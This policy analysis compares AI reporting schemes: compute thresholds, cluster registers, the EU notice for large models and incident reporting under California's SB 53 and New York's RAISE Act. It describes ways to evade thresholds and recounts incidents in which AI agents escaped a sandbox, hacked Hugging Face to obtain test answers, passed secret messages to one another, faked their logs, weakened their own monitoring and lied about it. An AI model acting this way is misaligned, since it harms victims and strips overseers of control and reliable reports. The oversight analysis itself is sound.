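President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the basis of the American system, on 30 October 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

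The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. A cluster meant machines in a single data centre, linked by networks faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at the speed used above, or half as many using simpler 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast.

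These two thresholds did not match well. A company needs around 23,400 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days at half of peak speed. Even by the more generous count of the chips' speed, a cluster of that size has less than half the capacity required for reporting. Officials could not have relied on the cluster reports to find every site that might be training a reportable model.

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department began sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, so it had to know whom to ask. Its proposed rule of September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) would have replaced the survey with a duty to report every quarter. Each report would have covered the quarter just ended and any plans for the next six months. A company planning to start training in August would have disclosed this in its reports for January to March and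 April to June.

The department also planned to make companies that stopped doing this work keep filing until they had sent seven quarterly reports affirming that nothing had changed. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) summarises these as affirmations that a company has no applicable activities to report. The reports would have let an official distinguish a company that had stopped training large models from one that had only stopped reporting.

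The order required little more than disclosure that a cluster existed, but it required much more about models, including who held the weights, how the company protected them, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harmful things. The department justified these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military. It wrote that the government needed to know how many US companies were developing these models or had the hardware to do so. The department would have kept the reports confidential.

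President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalized the rule. The department's power to demand information came from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could presumably require the reports again without a new law, as long as Congress keeps that Act in force.

The nearest federal replacement is Executive Order 14409, a voluntary scheme that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A classified test of cyber capabilities, not training compute, determines which models are covered. The Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the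 definition is too narrow. Its summary mentions no duty to report a training run or a cluster.

Officials may still know a fair amount about the leading companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to the think tank CSIS's report *Toward a Federal Framework*. But such agreements are least useful for models that a company never intends to release and for developers that haven't signed one, both of which the 2023 order would have covered.

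### Europe's two-week notice

Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, if a company estimates before the main training run that the model will pass the threshold, the two weeks start then. If the estimate is lower, the company must track its compute and notify the Commission later if the total rises above the threshold.

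The notice can be very short. Under the guidelines, it should include in particular the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the company estimated it. For the example above, the company would report 1.8 × 10^25 and explain the multiplication. From this, the Commission learns that a large model exists, or soon will, but almost nothing about how it works.

Passing the threshold creates a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings duties to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A company that wants to avoid these duties has to explain more. When it gives notice, it can argue that the model is an exception, but it must provide evidence. The Commission strongly advises it to include details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and how it selected the training data. The company cannot base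 its argument on safeguards, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still has risks to manage. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

If the Commission learns of such a model without being notified, it can still designate it. It can also designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The law firm Steptoe puts the maximum fine for breaching these obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €3 billion could owe up to €90 million for failing to notify the Commission, while New York would charge it $365,000 for a year without registration.

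The Commission must still find unreported models before it can designate them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now has a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, as Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Those companies don't have access to purely internal models, so the office would probably need a whistleblower to learn that one exists.

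### The list that the Commission must publish

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline and does not specify what each entry must contain.

It is unclear whether this list exists. The Commission's web page on Article 52 directs readers to the guidelines but not to a list. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say in September 2026 which model versions were available in the EU. A public list would not have fully answered that question, because it covers models rather than versions, but the Commission could at least have referred people to it.

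Officials do seem to have their own list. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce these rules, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Huxiu, more than 30 companies received one, though the Commission did not publish all their names. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. To send those questions, the office must have known, or believed it knew, which companies had such models. The notices probably helped, although the office could have identified many of the companies from their products.

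Publishing the names would let outsiders check for missing models, which these confidential notices do not. A researcher who knew of a model that seemed to belong on the list could ask why it was missing, or find out that its developer had won an exemption. Competitors would also have a strong incentive to check. The trade-secret exception is a reasonable ground for omitting an unreleased model, but hardly for omitting one that is already on sale to the public.

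### Models that a company never means to sell

The EU's notice can reveal a model long before its release, but it may not apply to a model that will never be released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu argues that this exclusion leaves a gap for test models inside leading laboratories. The guidelines likewise refer to companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market.

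If a company has to declare a training run only when it plans to offer the model to outsiders, the duty depends on the company's intent, which officials can't observe. A company that starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and files no notice can argue that it always planned to keep the model for its own staff. If it changes its mind and sells the model a year later, officials will get the notice a year late.

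The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Heron, the hypothetical internal model, might meet this test if it writes much of the code for a chatbot that its developer sells in Europe, and the Commission would then be entitled to a notice. The developer would reply that Heron is useful but not essential, because its engineers could write the code themselves. A court would have to settle the dispute, but it could do so only if someone had told it that Heron exists.

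### Splitting, distilling and renting

Several ways round a compute threshold depend on what the regulator leaves out of the total. The Commission's guidelines are specific about this:

| Compute spent on | Does it count towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Initial training, and later training by the same company | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including discarded data | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the company merges into this one | Yes |
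| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train this one | No |
| Training a separate model that scores this one's answers | No |
| Testing the model | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

The simplest way to avoid declaring a large training run would be to split it. A company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, stop, rename it and train it with another 9 × 10^24. This doesn't work in the EU, because the Commission treats everything after the start of the main training run as the same model. Training two smaller models and merging them doesn't work either.

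Splitting the work between companies is a more promising way to avoid notification. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 1.8 × 10^25 operations, a modification can use up to about 6 × 10^24 without a new notice. The limit spares thousands of small firms that adapt existing models, which seems right. But removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so the most worrying changes can fall well below the limit, and the Commission would know only about the original model.

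Distillation leaves a larger gap. A company trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Suppose the teacher has 500 billion active parameters and took 10^26 operations to train. The student has 50 billion and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 operations. The teacher generates 2 trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per active parameter for each token, which adds 2 × 10^24. The student's official total is 8 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold of 10^25, although training its teacher took ten times the threshold.

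There is a case for excluding the teacher's compute. A student is usually weaker than its teacher, and if the teacher's compute counted, even a tiny model for a phone could be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a student as posing systemic risk if it turns out to be unusually capable. The exclusion is most harmful when the teacher stays inside the company, since a regulator may then receive no notice about either model.

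A company can also move compute from training to inference, meaning the use of a finished model. If it lets the model work on a problem for 100 times as long, or runs thousands of copies together, it may get much better results without adding to the training total. A threshold on training compute doesn't capture this improvement. Counting inference too would mostly identify popular models rather than dangerous ones. The EU does count inference that produces private training data, so a company can't leave that compute out of the total when it uses the data to improve its next model.

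The exclusion for experiments, which covers compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", may also become harder to apply when an AI system runs the experiments, works out what went wrong and changes the training method.

A developer that rents chips from several cloud providers must still count all of its compute toward the legal total, but using several providers makes cheating harder to detect. If a company divided its 23,400 chips equally among five providers, each would see a customer with about 4,700 chips, roughly a twentieth of the 2023 order's cluster threshold using the lower figure for chip speed. Training one model across distant sites is slower and more difficult, but a company could run separate stages at different sites.

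The EU also accepts an honest estimate within 30%, so a company could estimate 9.5 × 10^24 operations, below the 10^25 notification threshold, for a model that really takes 1.2 × 10^25. This should only delay the notice, since the company also has to monitor how much computation it actually uses.

### A threshold that goes out of date

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time, even if nobody cheats. Better training methods let developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations, so some dangerous models fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips also let more companies exceed it with models that are no longer remarkable.

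Europe already faces the second problem. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, but it had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) did list a review among the Commission's priorities for the year.

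Raising the threshold would reduce the burden on companies far from the frontier, but most of that burden comes from the duties attached to systemic risk. The notice itself needs only one number and a short explanation. The EU could keep the notice at 10^25 and presume systemic risk only at a higher figure. The Commission would still hear about the models in between, and could designate any that were more capable than their compute suggested. Companies would also have less reason to stay just below the lower threshold if passing it only required a notice.

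### Estimating a cluster from outside

Outsiders can sometimes estimate the size of a cluster that nobody has declared to them. Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study by the research group Epoch AI. They bought high-resolution satellite images of the site's three zones and looked at the cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of the cooling units show roughly how much power the computers inside can use.

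The three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space, so the researchers concluded that the northern buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips. They counted four apparently complete buildings in the other zones and estimated their combined power capacity for computing at 286 megawatts.

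They then had to find out whether the buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite takes the picture. Three of the buildings seemed to be running, but the fourth did not. A public disclosure implied that the fourth was finished but not yet operating in September.

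The images can't show which chips are inside, so the researchers used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, with as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. To check this, they calculated that the site would have used about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, which they considered plausible. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

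The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. At the central estimate, a training run using all the chips at half their peak speed would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Across the interval, it would take between 17 and 65 days. The estimate is precise enough to establish that Horinger could train a frontier model by the American definition, but not to catch a moderate lie. If Huawei declared 45,000, a little over half of the central estimate, the figure would still be inside the interval.

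The study also can't show who uses the chips or what for. Huawei's documents indicate that the servers suit both training and running large models, and the site probably has many customers. The cooling towers would look much the same whether one laboratory was training an enormous model there or thousands of businesses were running chatbots. Outsiders can therefore check a declaration about a cluster far more easily than one about a training run.

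Chip supply gives a second, broader check. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips each company makes by each chip's performance, and estimated that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. An estimate like this helps bound the number of sites the size of Horinger that could exist in China, but it does not locate them, and it leaves out foreign chips, including smuggled ones.

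### Registers of cloud customers and chips

To connect a cluster with a training run, an official needs to know who is using the chips. Cloud providers already know who pays them, so some proposals would make them check who their customers are and report on them, much as banks must. The 2023 order included a version of this for foreign customers. In a message to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, Biden described new duties to keep records and report on foreign users of American cloud computing. Those duties ended with the rest of the order.

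ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a scheme like this to know how China is using compute and getting around chip export controls.

A register of cloud customers would be the best way to detect a company that rents from five providers, but only if each provider had to report fairly small customers. If the company rented 4,700 chips from each, none of them would report it under a threshold of 10,000 chips. Under a threshold of 1,000, all five would, and an official could add up the entries, provided the company rented under its own name. The lower threshold would also cover weather services, drug companies and banks that train nothing like a frontier model. Keeping the entries confidential and including only the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates would reduce the harm to these customers. The official could ask the few largest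 customers what they were doing.

Other proposals would register the chips themselves. The manufacturer would record the serial number and buyer of each advanced chip, and each owner would report its location and any sale. Officials could then look for large groups of chips that did not match any declared cluster. If chips disappeared, officials could use the register to find the last known owner, who would have to account for them.

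A chip register is feasible partly because few companies design the most advanced chips. But it would miss chips sold before it opened unless their owners reported them, and a country can easily compel only the manufacturers and owners within its jurisdiction. An American register could track Nvidia's chips through their first sale and perhaps several resales, but it would not include the 105,000 Ascend chips at Horinger unless China agreed to share its records.

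## Reporting that an incident happened

An incident is usually over by the time anyone reports it, and most of the evidence is in the company's own logs, so outsiders have little chance of noticing an unreported incident. Registered chips and clusters are easier to check because they last for years, and an official who doubts an entry can inspect them.

An incident report can also be the first sign that a system exists. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, revealed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it during an internal test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". In explaining the break-in, OpenAI also disclosed that this unreleased model existed.

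### Four items on a form

California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Each law makes a state office set up a reporting mechanism with the same four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
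- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

This is close to a pure existence disclosure. The last item could reveal an internal model that no other filing mentions. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model that its developer never sells, tricks the engineers who monitor it, and the developer decides that this qualifies as a reportable incident. From the report, an official would learn that staff are using a frontier model and that something has gone wrong with it. But neither law lists the model's name among the four items, so an official who receives two such reports may not know whether they concern the same model.

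California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, but the form only has to include the day it happened. If a report arrives on 1 September about an event on 10 June, the official can't tell from those dates whether the company met its deadline or missed it by two months. Requiring the discovery date on the form would fix this.

Members of the public can use the same mechanism, which could help when the victim notices an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. But Hugging Face would have struggled to explain why the intrusion qualified for reporting, since it did not yet know whose models were responsible. Both states' offices must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

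### Deadlines in the states and the EU

METR's comparison of the frontier AI laws also gives the deadlines in Illinois and the EU. The EU's deadlines come from its code of practice for general-purpose models.

| Where | What has happened | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
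| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | AI Office |
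| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

New York's deadline is shorter than California's and can also start earlier. It runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't postpone it by taking longer to decide whether the facts amount to an incident. In California, a company could argue that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers finished their analysis.

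The 24-hour rule applies only while there is still a danger. If a model escaped control and someone died as a result, but the developer had already shut the model down, California would allow the full 15 days to report the incident.

The EU's code also requires much more explanation after the initial notice. While an incident is unresolved, the developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures. In the American states, a developer "may" amend its report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. The European approach seems better, because a company can quickly disclose that something happened and take longer to work out why.

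California and New York require all frontier developers to report incidents, but only large developers, as measured by revenue, can be fined for failing to do so. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in both states, and New York can charge up to $3 million for later ones. A well-funded developer with little revenue would therefore not face these fines if it failed to report an incident.

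### A definition built around injury

The short form is useful only if an incident qualifies. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York State Senate's text of RAISE uses the same definition:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
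- The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count, and the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The threshold for catastrophic risk is again more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Covered incidents include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

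Only the clause on deception can cover a near miss. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have to report the theft to California only if it killed or injured someone. A signatory of the EU's code would have to report it within five days. The explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that late amendments to the bill added the condition about death or bodily injury. The earlier version covered any theft of weights or loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

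The amended wording covers runaway software poorly, because an agent that breaks into computers mostly harms data, businesses and finances rather than people. An attack that did $900 million of damage and injured nobody would qualify only if the model had also deceived its developer. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, transcribed by CalMatters, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She was right about attacks that cause only financial losses, but she mistakenly applied the threshold of 50 people to loss of control, for which a single injury is enough.

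One reasonable argument for keeping the definition narrow is that models try to get round restrictions all the time in testing, and an office that received a report about every attempt might overlook the important ones. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. But a law could require reports before anyone is injured without covering every attempt. For example, a duty to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers would cover far fewer events than a duty to report every misbehaving test run.

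California law encourages developers to report incidents involving models trained with too little compute to count as frontier models, but does not require it. At the August hearing, a witness from Anthropic said that a model below the frontier was involved in an incident the company had disclosed, and suggested asking whether the compute threshold was still right.

### The attack on Hugging Face

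To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get into OpenAI's research network, where they worked their way across several computers to one that could connect to the internet. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in with the help of stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

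METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. The laws don't define where one incident ends and the next begins, so this could be reported as one incident or many, though most people would probably count the whole attack as one.

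Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, so most of the definition did not apply. KQED reports that the law also expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion appears only in the clause on deception, and it covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. If the agents faked their logs to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the exclusion should not apply, because the test was not meant to elicit that behavior.

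OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", since the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and caused nowhere near $1 billion of damage. But the risk can increase without a catastrophe. Models that can leave their developer's network, hide what they are doing and attack an outside company show that a much worse incident is possible. This is a close question. Snow gave his answer about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings on the agents' behaviour.

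OpenAI's representative at the hearing declined to give a legal classification while the company was finishing its own investigation. He said that "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings, and that relevant factors included whether a model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it. Agents that hack another company to cheat in an exam are arguably still pursuing the objective they were given, but that would be an odd reason to leave the event off the state's list.

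A developer decides whether an incident must be reported, and it does not have to notify anyone when it decides that one doesn't. The EU's database handles a similar problem better, because a provider that considers its system exempt must still register it. A developer could likewise send a one-line notice of each serious incident it judged to be below the threshold, so that the official could disagree with the decision.

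Once the public knew about the attack, oversight followed quickly. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and legislators questioned the company in public. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that even OpenAI called for stronger rules. But the outside investigators worked on OpenAI's terms. They could examine only 18 days, 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded.

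### The Medicare breach and other cases

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The Australian government learned of this only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, though he described its direct effects as minor (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government may also have moved slowly, since emails and text messages revealed delays in Canberra (Information Age, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

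On the known facts, SB 53 did not require a report. Nobody was injured, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Even for a reportable breach, OpenAI would only have had to notify a state office in Sacramento within 15 days. That office may forward reports within the state and to the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office will be able to share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include the Australian government.

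Neither law requires a developer to tell the victim. KQED points out that California makes companies disclose when hackers have breached their data, but doesn't require comparable public disclosure from a company whose own model did the hacking. The developer may be the only one who knows about the breach, and the victim can't disclose it, change its passwords or check its files until it finds out.

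Under the EU's code, which OpenAI has signed, the Medicare breach might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has to be reported within five days. But OpenAI could have argued that an intrusion with minor effects was not serious. The AI Office also had no power to enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, and its job is to receive reports for the EU, not to warn the Australian government.

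By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more, which are the most likely to fall under the clause on deception. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. A lawyer could still argue that the agent weakened the monitoring openly and lied only afterwards, and so did not use deception to subvert it. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, which would also make it harder to show an increase in catastrophic risk.

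| Event | How the public learned of it | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | Reuters investigation | Probably not |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal, June | Australian government, in September | Probably not |
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The state says no, but this is arguable |
| Unreleased OpenAI model escapes its sandbox and posts to GitHub | OpenAI, in July | Probably not |
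| Anthropic and Meta systems gain unauthorised access to other organisations' systems | The companies | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents weaken their own monitoring | OpenAI, in October | Perhaps |

No one was clearly required to report any of these events. The public heard about them because a victim, a reporter or the developer chose to disclose them. In the German case, the developer had not disclosed the event before Reuters found out.

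### Why the count can rise when harm falls

OpenAI's 19 cases look alarming beside the zero that many of its competitors have published. But a count of reported incidents depends on at least three things:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share the company detects × share of those it reports

Suppose a company's agents cause 40 incidents in one year. The company detects half of them and reports a fifth of those, so the public hears about 40 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4. The next year the agents cause 30 incidents, but the company has better monitoring and a more open reporting policy. It detects 80% of them and reports half of those, so the public hears about 30 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 12. The published count has tripled even though the number of incidents fell by a quarter.

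Most incidents can go unreported even in hospitals, where staff are used to a reporting system. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the US health department's inspector general, compared hospitals' incident reports with harm that reviewers had found by examining patients' records. It estimated that the reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harmful events, partly because staff misunderstood what counted as harm. AI developers have less practice at reporting, and lawyers can dispute almost every clause in the definition of an incident, so there is little reason to expect developers to do better.

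The inspector general could calculate that percentage only because the patients' records provided an independent list of events. The closest equivalent for AI would be the developer's logs, and an auditor could search a random sample of them for incidents the company had missed or left out. Faked logs, like those in the Hugging Face case, would make this harder. Victims provide another check, because if most of the organisations that discover an AI intrusion find that the developer has already reported it, the count is probably fairly complete.

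Reporting when each incident happened also helps. OpenAI's published total grew during the summer and autumn, but most of the events had happened in May or June, so the growth mostly reflects when OpenAI found the cases or decided to publish them. The dates don't show that its agents had become safer by August, because OpenAI may not have published the later cases yet.

Comparing companies by the incidents they disclose is even riskier. In July, KQED could find only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had none. Meta has since publicised an incident of its own. If legislators and customers assume that the company with the most disclosed incidents is the most dangerous, every developer will learn to disclose fewer. A reporting duty that applied equally to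 all developers would reduce this problem, because a company would have to break the law to look safer by staying silent.

### What California has received

California does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as New York's will be, so a journalist can't obtain them through a public records request.

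The first official figures should come from California's annual summary for its legislature and governor. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's list of required agency reports. New York's first summary is due a year later. Both must be anonymised and aggregated, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

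Anonymity will probably work worst for incidents that people already know about. If the summary mentions an attack by several models on a company that hosts AI tools, readers will recognise it. An incident that never reached the press could stay anonymous, but the summary would still disclose that it had happened. The emergency office could make the summary more useful by stating how many reports involved internal use, since it already collects that information. It could also separate developers' reports from the public's and state how many reports it rejected as below the threshold.

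California's incident figures could become less complete if Congress or a federal agency creates a reporting rule. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to send reports to California. New York allows the same substitution but requires developers to send the state a copy of the federal report when they file it.

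The legislature may change the definition before then. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session at another hearing on 27 October. The recommendations the Governor of California released in November include expanding incident reporting. If the first summary contains no incidents, legislators can compare it with the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October.

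## What the cases share, where they differ, and how a list can be checked

One way to check any list is to find something in an outside source that ought to be on the list, then look for its entry. Legislators will be doing this if they compare California's incident summary with OpenAI's published cases. How often this check is possible depends on how much evidence a system leaves outside the control of whoever must declare it.

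| Scheme | Trigger | Reporting unit | Recipient | Timing | Penalty for not declaring | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Agency starts developing or acquiring AI | Use case | OMB, then the public | Yearly | None set | Contracts, auditors |
| New York City's list | Agency used a tool in the past year | Tool | Public | Yearly | None set | Contracts, except for in-house tools |
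| UK recording standard | Tool enters pilot or full use | Tool | Public | From the pilot stage | None; it is policy, not law | Information requests, a charity's list |
| EU high-risk database | Sale or first use of a listed kind of system | System | Public; officials only for policing and borders | Beforehand | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Public buyers look for the entry |
| China's generative AI filings | Offering a service to the public | Service | Regulator, with a short public list | Before launch, in practice | No launch, in practice | Filing numbers shown in apps |
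| California's internal-use summaries | Company assesses the risk of internal use | Assessment | State emergency office | Quarterly, or on another reasonable schedule | Up to $1 million | Almost none |
| New York's register of developers | Large developer works on a frontier model in the state | Developer | State office; names are public | Beforehand, then every two years | $1,000 a day | Products on sale, Illinois's register |
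| EU notice of large models | Training compute reaches 10^25 operations | Model | European Commission | Within two weeks | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Products on sale, estimates of clusters |
| US cluster reports (cancelled in 2025) | Having a cluster above 10^20 operations a second | Cluster | Commerce Department | Quarterly, as proposed | Lapsed | Satellite images, chip sales |
| Incident reports in California and New York | Critical safety incident | Incident | State office | 15 days or 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Victims |

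In all of these schemes, the organisation that has the system also makes the first decision about whether the duty covers it.

Public agencies leave the best records because they spend public money. In a 2026 audit, GAO reported that about 80% of AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, involved some contracting. Large computing clusters leave physical evidence of how much a company could train, but not of what it trained.

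An internal model leaves almost no physical evidence. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up one terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. The remaining evidence is mostly logs that the company controls and the testimony of employees it pays.

So a declaration is most useful where it is hardest to check. A reporter could probably find the contract for a purchased tool that New York City left off its list, but officials would have nothing to compare a developer's filing with if it left out a model like the hypothetical Heron.

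### Five ways to leave something out

Organizations can avoid disclosing a system by arguing that the rules do not cover it. US federal agencies can argue that a score is not the "principal basis" for a decision, and a European provider can deny that its product is on the high-risk list. The definition of AI can also leave systems out. According to GAO's audit, government-wide rules required US agencies to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) notes that the European Commission's guidelines give linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical formulas, as examples of systems that are not AI. Yet a simple formula can wrongly flag a benefit claim just as a neural network can. The best remedy in the table is the EU's rule that providers must register even the systems they consider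 exempt.

A rule about what counts as one entry has to deal with both bundling and splitting. The IRS had a model for choosing tax returns to audit for research. Two other units began using it to choose returns that looked risky, but the IRS kept all three uses in one entry. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and might need its own risk label. IRS officials disagreed because the uses had a similar goal. A company does the opposite when it divides a training run to keep each part small.

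A developer can stay under a threshold by distilling a large model into a smaller one, renting chips from several clouds, or earning less than $500 million. Each threshold has a reason, usually to spare small organisations, so removing them all would be a mistake. The two-step threshold suggested for the EU's notice, where the expensive duties apply only above the higher step, would suit other schemes too.

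GAO found 43 IRS uses of AI that had begun before August 2022 but did not appear in the agency's internal inventory until 2023 or later. In November 2022 the IRS started work on a tool to identify possible insider threats, but it did not list the tool until June 2025. Officials blamed changing requirements and slow communication. That is believable, but a deliberate delay would look the same. If each entry gave the start date and the declaration date, anyone could calculate the delay.

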